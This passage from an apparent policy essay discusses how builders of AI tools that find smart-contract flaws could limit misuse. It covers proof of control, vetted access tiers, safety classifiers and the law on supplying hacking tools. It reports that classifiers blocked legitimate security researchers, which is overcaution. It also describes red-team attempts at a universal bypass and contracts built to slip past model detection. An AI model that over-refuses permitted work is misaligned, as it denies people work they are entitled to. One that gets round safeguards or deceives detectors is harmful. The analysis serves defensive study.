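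The weakness of this approach is that a detailed finding can help a thief almost as much as the tool would, while a vague one may not convince an honest developer.

A host could avoid this problem by writing and running the proof of concept itself. It would tell the developer that a simulated attack had taken, say, $400,000, but would not share the attack code. After the developer changed the contract, the host would run the same attack again and report whether it still worked. The developer would have to trust the host, but would get most of the benefit of a proof of concept without either side sending one.

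### Proving control of a contract

Anthropic says its scanner is for "code you own", and eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* reports that customers must connect it to the code repositories they authorise Claude to assess. This is a reasonable check for a company's private code, but it does little to stop outsiders from scanning a DeFi service that publishes its source code, because anyone can copy that code into their own repository.

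Blockchains offer a better test of whether a user has permission to scan a contract. A contract's administrator can use a secret key to sign a message that anyone can verify. A scanner could accept a live contract only with a signature from the key that can upgrade or pause it. If the project has hired an auditor, the signed message could name the auditor and an expiry date. The test costs almost nothing, works for developers who want to stay anonymous, and sends the findings to someone who can act on them. *EvoPoC* describes a plan to limit users to contracts they have permission to test, and a signature would let the tool's developers check that permission.

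The signature proves control of only one contract, but many contracts share code, so someone who controls a copy of a popular contract could learn about flaws in the original. The host would therefore have to check whether submitted code matches, or nearly matches, other live contracts. If another contract with the same flaw held large sums, the host could tell that contract's team first and delay the report to the person who asked. This would sometimes delay reports to honest projects that reuse code.

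The rule also needs an exception for contracts that haven't been deployed, since there is nothing to control yet and a scan is most useful at that stage. The host could accept such code if it didn't resemble a contract already holding assets.

Requiring proof of control would exclude some people with good reasons to scan. Bounty hunters don't control the contracts they examine, and neither do users who want to know if their savings are safe. A scanner couldn't safely tell users even whether a contract has a flaw, since thieves could use that answer to choose targets. An abandoned contract may have no key, or the developer who holds it may have disappeared. A deployer's signature shows who launched a contract, but that person may have no power to repair it. The requirement therefore stops thieves from using the scanner to find victims, but leaves out contracts that nobody controls.

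### Vetting the people instead

Bounty hunters and auditors could get access if the builder checked who they were rather than which contract they controlled. OpenAI does this through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which it describes as a framework based on identity and trust. In August 2026 it announced two levels of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for approved individuals and organisations.

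Blue removes some of the filters around OpenAI's general models for defensive work such as finding flaws and testing patches. Red adds specialised models, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, for people whose authorised work includes developing exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced attack requests that each model completed in an internal test.

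| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The test measured whether a model would do as asked, not how well. The models' ranking on skill is less clear. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into exploits in one test, but did worse than Sol in another that scored finding and reporting flaws, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter reports. Approval for Red mainly gives users a model that refuses less. An auditor who wants a proof of concept for a contract may well need Red, while Blue should be enough for reviewing code.

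OpenAI verifies users' identities, monitors use and requires legal promises from users. From September it also required individual users to have a hardware security key, a physical device that makes an account harder to steal. OpenAI says that even approved users must not test systems without authorisation. This rule is sensible for company networks, but nobody can authorise tests of an abandoned contract, so a white-hat hacker who tested one to protect its users might break the rule.

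Vetting DeFi's auditors would be a large job. *Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025) studies thousands of audit reports from hundreds of firms, and counts independent bounty hunters as a second type of auditor. A builder short of time will naturally start with the best-known firms. Those firms could then find more flaws and win more clients, which would make them look even more deserving in the next round of vetting. Vetting by country has a similar effect. Claude Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to US organisations, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, although DeFi's developers live all over the world.

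The companies that grant access may also compete with those who ask for it. Harrison (2026) reports in *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal* that OpenAI was in talks to buy Trail of Bits, an auditor whose clients include many large crypto projects. If the sale went through, other auditors would be asking OpenAI, their rival's owner, for its strongest tools. Published criteria, an outside appeals process and places reserved for small firms would help.

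Anonymous researchers are harder to accommodate. The white-hat who rescued the money in one of the SCONE-bench cases never gave a name, and would fail an identity check. A builder could instead accept a record of valid bounty reports, with a platform vouching for the person behind them. Such a record shows skill and past honesty, but someone who has earned $50,000 from honest reports may still be tempted to exploit a flaw worth $5 million, and the police would have no named suspect.

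Limiting access to named people does not rule out theft. Suppose 200 firms each give access to ten people, and each person has a one-in-5,000 chance of misusing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 33%, and stolen passwords add to the risk. A builder can limit the damage by capping how many contracts each user may scan and by running the tool on its own computers, where closing an account ends the access. If the builder has instead sent out copies of a scaffold, a single leak can defeat the purpose of restricting access.

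Monitoring should work unusually well in DeFi because the thefts are public. After each theft, the tool's host can check its records to see who had scanned the robbed contract. A match wouldn't prove guilt, since the project's own auditor would also appear, but it would give investigators a short list. Approved users who know this should be less likely to steal than if they had only promised to behave.

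### General release with safeguards

Anthropic ended part of its head start after about nine weeks, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 runs with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. If a classifier detects one about cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic kept Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 without the cybersecurity restrictions, for vetted users.

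The restrictions appear hard to bypass. Anthropic reports that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal bypass, although the UK's AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. In another outside test, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single requests. Anthropic thinks preventing every bypass is probably impossible, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and expensive enough to catch.

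The classifiers soon blocked legitimate researchers. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, complained that Fable 5 rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", according to SC Media. Matt Suiche, another security veteran, found that a request to write secure code triggered them. Anthropic admitted that the classifiers were stricter than it would like, but said they affected fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure covers all users, most of whom don't work in security. If 2% of sessions were security work, the classifiers could interrupt every one of them and still affect well under 5% of all sessions.

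A contract auditor could use Fable 5 for only some of their work. Anthropic intended the model's classifiers to allow help with fixing known flaws, but to block exploit development, bug bounty work, security tests of financial infrastructure, and the discovery of flaws that other widely available models would miss. The last restriction depends on what attackers could already do with other models, so it should loosen as those models improve. Anthropic lists "general financial or crypto crimes and wallet stealing" among the topics these classifiers don't cover. It has separate classifiers for some of the listed topics and doesn't consider others harmful, but it doesn't specify which group includes crypto theft.

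Fable 5.1, released later in 2026, can look for flaws, but requests for exploits still go to an Opus model. Anthropic expected about 60% fewer interruptions per session in its coding tool. A small DeFi team can now have its own source code checked by one of the best models without applying to anyone. A thief can also use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, but has to write the exploit with something else. Requests to scan compiled programs also go to an Opus model, and these presumably include scans of the contracts without published source code that thieves have been robbing.

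By late November, security teams could apply for Claude Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's verification programme, and Anthropic's scanner ran on the same model, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. But applying takes time that a team under attack doesn't have. Anthropic can also be forced to suspend access for everyone, as it was in June when a US government order made it suspend both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

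Monitoring reduces privacy. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, which an auditor might not like when the traffic describes a client's unrepaired flaws. Anthropic has since developed a system that leaves the records with the customer, who also does any human review by default. This protects clients better, but a dishonest firm would be reviewing itself, and only Anthropic's automated checks could catch it. Even 30 days may be too short for DeFi, because a thief can use a flaw long after finding it.

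None of these safeguards works once a company releases a model's weights. A company that plans to release them could instead remove material about cyberattacks from the training data, which would limit every copy of the model.

Filtering a model's training data would probably have little effect on its ability to find flaws in smart contracts. Finding them takes general skill at reading code and reasoning about money, and a company can't remove that skill without ruining the model for programmers. People with the weights can also train the model further on whatever the company left out. Filtering may still deter a few unskilled users, and it doesn't require the company to decide who counts as a defender. But it may also make the model worse for honest auditors, and it gives them no head start over attackers.

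## What do the law and research ethics require of those who publish?

Running a flaw-finding agent on a private copy of a blockchain is rarely a legal problem. Using it on a live contract can be a crime, even if the researcher means well. Whether its builders can lawfully give it to other people depends mostly on what the builders intend and, in some countries, also on what they expect those people to do with it.

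### Private tests and live contracts

The Budapest Convention, a treaty opened for signature in 2001, requires its members to outlaw a list of computer crimes. The first crime listed in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), a recent edition of the text, is intentional access to a computer system "without right". An agent that attacks a simulated chain on its builders' own computers doesn't enter anyone else's system, and the blockchain data it copies is public.

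Live contracts are different because a transaction changes a record that other people rely on. According to *Computer Misuse Act*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, unauthorised access is an offence in England and Wales only if the person knows it is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years, or five if the person intended a further crime such as theft. Someone who knowingly does an unauthorised act that impairs a computer can get up to ten years, even if they were only reckless about the damage. A researcher whose live test accidentally froze a contract might therefore face the more serious charge.

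Written rules can help show what a researcher knew. In a case about an employee who misused client accounts, the House of Lords held that an employee is guilty only if the employer has clearly defined the limits of their access. Bug bounty rules may define limits in a similar way. Most DeFi programmes require researchers to test on a simulated copy, so a participant who attacks the real contract would struggle to claim they had permission. An abandoned contract has no such rules, so the researcher has neither a clear prohibition nor consent.

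The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime* (2014) describes it as protecting government computers, bank computers and computers connected to the internet from trespass, damage, espionage and use in fraud. The Act's fraud provision, in the text published by WIPO Lex, applies to someone who knowingly accesses a computer without authorisation, or beyond what they are allowed, and obtains something of value with intent to defraud. A team that only publishes software doesn't do this, though prosecutors might try to link the team to someone else's crime.

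In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. Its definition, which Legal News reprinted, covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw. They must try to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to make that kind of system or its users safer. A careful test of a live contract could qualify. A white-hat hacker who moves other people's money is in a weaker position, because moving it goes well beyond finding out whether a flaw exists.

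This policy gives less protection than a defence written into law would. The CyberUp Campaign's *CyberUp view on the DoJ's new guidance for prosecutors* points out that state prosecutors can still bring charges under their own laws, and that companies can still sue. In cryptocurrency, IOTA's developers threatened to sue researchers who had reported a flaw. The definition concerns access to computers, so it does not directly address publishing a tool.

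Researchers may not know which country's law applies. English courts can hear a case of unauthorised computer access if the accused or the target computer was in the country, or if the activity may have passed through a server there. Computers in many countries hold copies of a public blockchain, so a prosecutor could argue that an attack on one contract had targets in all those countries.

### Supplying a tool under the Budapest Convention

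Article 6 of the Convention covers making hacking tools or passing them on, but only if the program is "designed or adapted primarily" for certain computer crimes and the person intends it to be used for one of them. The article excludes tools made for purposes such as authorised testing or protecting a computer system. Countries can opt out of most of the article, as long as they outlaw supplying stolen passwords and similar access codes.

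The word "primarily" matters for dual-use software. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) states that this condition alone will usually exclude dual-use devices, and Germany's Constitutional Court later quoted the passage. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but it was the official explanation when countries signed.

DeFi theft may not be one of the crimes that Article 6 refers to, which are illegal access, interception, and interference with data or with a computer system. Anyone may send instructions to a public contract, and a thief who exploits an error in its logic can argue that the contract allowed every step. Article 8, on computer fraud, fits better because it covers anyone who dishonestly causes someone else to lose property by entering data, with or without permission to use the system. But Article 6 doesn't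 list Article 8, so the treaty doesn't clearly require countries to outlaw tools that are useful only for this kind of fraud.

That gap may not protect builders. Article 11 requires countries to punish anyone who helps others commit any of these crimes, including fraud, and intends the crime to happen. National laws go further. British prosecutors can consider a separate offence of making or supplying articles for use in fraud, which carries up to ten years in prison. Germany's provision on preparing computer fraud resembles its law on hacking tools.

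### When misuse is likely

Under British law, a supplier can commit an offence without intending a crime. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, set out in *Computer misuse offences*, makes it an offence to make or supply an article intending that someone will use it for unauthorised access or impairment, or to supply one "believing that it is likely" that someone will. An article can be any program or electronic data, so a proof of concept could count as well as a complete agent. The maximum sentence is two years.

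The Act doesn't define "likely". The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider what the article does and how carefully the supplier considered who would use it, such as whether they released it to a closed, vetted list of security professionals or on the open internet. A mere suspicion that someone might misuse it is not enough.

The chance that someone uses a tool for a crime depends heavily on how many people get it. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient has a one-in-500 chance of doing so. If 50 people have the tool, the chance that at least one uses it for a crime is about 10%. If 1,000 people download it, the chance is about 86%, even though nearly all of them are honest. A court might not combine the risk across users in this way, but if it did, a builder who had made the same calculation before posting the tool would find it hard to deny believing that misuse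 was likely.

Prosecutors also consider whether the article is solely for committing offences, whether it is widely used for legitimate purposes, whether it is already installed on many systems, and whether legitimate sellers offer it commercially. These criteria favour established products over new research tools, because a newly released university agent has no user base and no commercial seller. The team would have to rely on the agent's purpose and on evidence that auditors and developers wanted it.

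A prosecution must also be in the public interest. Under the guidance, prosecutors consider, among other things, whether the offender mainly wanted money and whether they took sophisticated steps to hide their identity. Neither would apply to a named academic who gives away software for research. In one of the guidance's sentencing examples, a teenager used and sold a program that floods websites with traffic. It was used in 1.7 million attacks, and the Court of Appeal set the sentence at 21 months. Prosecutors also consider the victims' losses, however, and a large theft with a published agent could make them more interested in the people who released it.

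### What a program is for

German law depends more on the program's purpose. Section 202c of the criminal code punishes anyone who prepares certain computer crimes by making or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit them. The maximum sentence is now two years, according to LexMea's *§ 202c StGB*.

Three people asked the Constitutional Court to review this law, and their cases are unusually relevant to a university team. One was a computer science professor who posted security-testing tools for students on a personal website. Anyone could download them, and the professor had heard that some students misused them. The others were a manager at a security-testing company and a Linux user worried about possessing a common network scanner.

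In *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to hear three complaints because the complainants did not risk prosecution for the activities they had described. Under section 202c of the German Criminal Code, a program is not illegal merely because it is suitable, or even especially suitable, for crime. Its developer must have made or modified it with the intention of committing crimes, and there must be outward evidence of that intention, such as the program's design or advertising aimed at illegal use. Dual-use tools therefore fall outside section 202c. Even malware is generally lawful to obtain and pass on for tests that the system's owner has agreed to.

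That reassures builders of agents that only detect flaws. An agent that writes exploits is a harder case, because someone could cite its design as evidence of a harmful purpose. A1's profit test might look suspicious, but it also prevents false alarms, and a team can explain this defensive purpose in the paper and the software's documentation. The court left such details to the criminal courts. The professor's tools also did less than a modern agent, which can find a flaw and write the attack for its user.

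If a thief modifies a published agent for use in crime, the modified version could meet the German test. The intention would be the thief's, and the builders would not become liable just for writing the original version.

| Rule | What the tool must be | What the supplier must intend or believe |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | A program designed primarily for hacking offences | Intends someone to use it for one |
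| UK, section 3A | Any program or electronic data | Intends someone to use it for an offence, or believes this is likely |
| Germany, section 202c | A program whose developer made it for hacking offences, with outward evidence of this | Expects and accepts that someone will use it for one |

The entry for Germany gives the lowest level of intent that most legal commentators considered sufficient, and the court worked on that basis.

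Many German researchers still find the law too uncertain. The Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), the country's computer science society, argues that the law prevents outsiders from responsibly reporting flaws, while EU law requires companies to report them. The society told the court in 2009 that section 202c was too broad, because programs don't have a single clear purpose. Rudl (2026), in *Raus aus der Grauzone*, calls reform overdue. An earlier government draft would have protected researchers who access systems in good faith but left section 202c alone, according to heise online's *The new cybercriminal law*. Its drafters expected this protection to cover preparations for such access as well. They may be right about someone who builds a tool for their own research, but the protection would help less with a tool that strangers can download.

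### Export controls

Publishing software or sending it abroad can also raise questions of export law. Countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. A 2013 amendment added intrusion software, which the EU's Dual-Use Regulation 2021/821 also controls. Happe and colleagues explain that researchers, bounty platforms and large technology companies objected that such rules obstructed ordinary work, such as telling a colleague abroad about a flaw. The United States declined to adopt the amendment as first written, and negotiators later narrowed it to allow benign security work.

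The change helps with reports of individual flaws, but it doesn't automatically clear every tool. An agent that exploits contracts isn't clearly intrusion software, since it may never break into a computer in the usual sense. That argument is weaker if the team also lets the agent attack ordinary servers. Restricting access doesn't avoid the problem, because sending the tool to an approved auditor abroad may count as an export. University teams should therefore ask their export-control office before they release anything, even to a small group.

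In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Export controls can therefore reach general AI models as well as specialised hacking tools, and can interrupt access for users who have done nothing wrong. A scaffold that depends on one of these models would stop working during a suspension, although its users could switch to another model.

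The order does not show that a university's scaffold needs a licence. Anthropic had trained and was running some of the most capable models in the world, while a scaffold contains no model and can do little without one. Anthropic could also comply by closing access. A university can take down its code but can't retrieve the copies people have already downloaded, so an order after publication would achieve much less.

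### Review before publication

Publishing an AI tool can be lawful and still be irresponsible. A team that doesn't want anyone to steal could stay within the law while publishing a powerful agent that many more thieves than defenders are ready to use.

Happe and colleagues suggest borrowing a procedure from the life sciences, where institutions give extra scrutiny to research that others could turn into biological weapons. Before builders published a new offensive security system, a university's review board would judge how it might spread and do harm. The most dangerous systems, such as one that could sabotage critical infrastructure by itself, would stay private, and researchers would test them only in isolation. Builders would withhold other tools if releasing them would help malicious users significantly more than defenders.

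Nobody has measured either side of that comparison for a DeFi tool, so a board would have to decide on weak evidence. Many boards also have more experience of protecting experiment participants than of judging software. But a board could still usefully ask whether the agent has run on live contracts, who has been told about the flaws it found, whether someone with no training could operate it, and which parts the team plans to keep back.

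Such a board would control only its own university's researchers. The biology comparison is weaker here, as Happe and colleagues acknowledge, because a laboratory is expensive to set up and a language model is cheap to use. Stopping one university from publishing may therefore prevent less misuse than it would in biology. Review can still prevent a careless release, and it takes few resources compared with building the agent.

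It also has to happen early. Gervais and Zhou could withdraw their promise to release A1 only because they had not yet published the code. Peer review would often come too late, since many computer scientists put their papers and software online before a journal or conference accepts them.

Educators have dealt with the same problem for longer. According to two studies described by Happe and colleagues, attack techniques have to be taught because defenders need to understand them. The studies recommend codes of conduct, supervision, and checks on who may take the course. A lecturer can apply these measures to known students, and the German professor partly did so by warning students not to break into other people's computers. But the measures do not work on strangers who download the same tools from a website.

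### Ethics statements in smart-contract papers

Most ethics statements in recent papers on smart contracts concern the data. *Prompt to Pwn* addresses ethics in a footnote, which says that its real contracts come from public incident reports, that proofs of concept for them were already public, and that the team releases no new exploits. The footnote doesn't mention the software, which can write exploits for contracts outside the dataset. The team plans to release the software once the paper is accepted, and the paper's appendix already contains the full set of instructions.

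*The Deception Delta* (Schefold, 2026) goes further in protecting live contracts, because it used 13 contracts that Schefold wrote for the study and never deployed on a public blockchain. Schefold, who works for the police in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, tested whether language models can recognise a contract whose owner has hidden a way to take users' deposits. The 22 models detected the theft mechanism in 41% of tests on contracts not designed to mislead them, but in only 21% of tests on deceptive ones. For the most difficult disguises, the rate was 2 to 4%.

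This research is valuable to investigators because the police may look for an outside attacker who doesn't exist if a model mistakes a contract built to steal for an honest one that was hacked. But the published material includes the deceptive contracts, and a fraudster could deploy something similar. Schefold used a Claude Opus model to help write the contracts and tested each one against it, so that later contracts avoided whatever had given earlier ones away. Nobody deployed the contracts during the study, which protects people from the experiment but doesn't limit what readers do with the results.

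The risk from these contracts is smaller than the detection rates suggest, because each model was given only machine code, had no tools and gave a single answer. A careful investigator could run the contract and trace where the money goes. Schefold's main text refers to an appendix for the ethical discussion.

The table separates the limits that five papers placed on their experiments or data from their decisions about release.

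| Paper | Limit on the experiment or data | Decision about release |
|---|---|---|
| *Prompt to Pwn* | Real attacks that were already public | Code, instructions and raw data to become open source |
| *The Deception Delta* | Contracts written for the study and never deployed | Contracts, instructions, responses and scripts released |
| *CyberChainBench* | Public incidents, with contracts already patched, abandoned or drained | Benchmark released, with two of its three tasks described as defensive |
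| *SCDBench* | Contracts whose source code was already public | Evaluation material released, without an exploit-writing system |
| *EvoPoC* | Flaws in live contracts described only by category | Full system for vetted users with permission to test |

Of these, *SCDBench* and *EvoPoC* most directly address what others could do with the released system, though the decision about release was easier for *SCDBench* because it doesn't need an attack agent.

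Limits on data are popular partly because they are easy to state and check. A reader can confirm, for example, that an attack was public before a paper appeared. To justify releasing a tool, its builders have to predict who will use it and what it will let those people do that they couldn't do already. The prediction may be wrong, but reviewers could challenge it if the builders briefly explained which users they expect, what a general coding agent can already do on the same contracts, and why they released or withheld each part.

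Such an explanation could also matter in court, because British prosecutors consider what thought a supplier gave to a tool's likely users. It would help a team that had good reasons to expect mostly defensive use and restricted access to the riskiest parts, but it could hurt one that predicted widespread theft and posted everything anyway. A team that predicts widespread theft should change its release plan, because leaving the prediction out of the paper wouldn't protect the users of vulnerable contracts, or the team itself if prosecutors obtained its emails.
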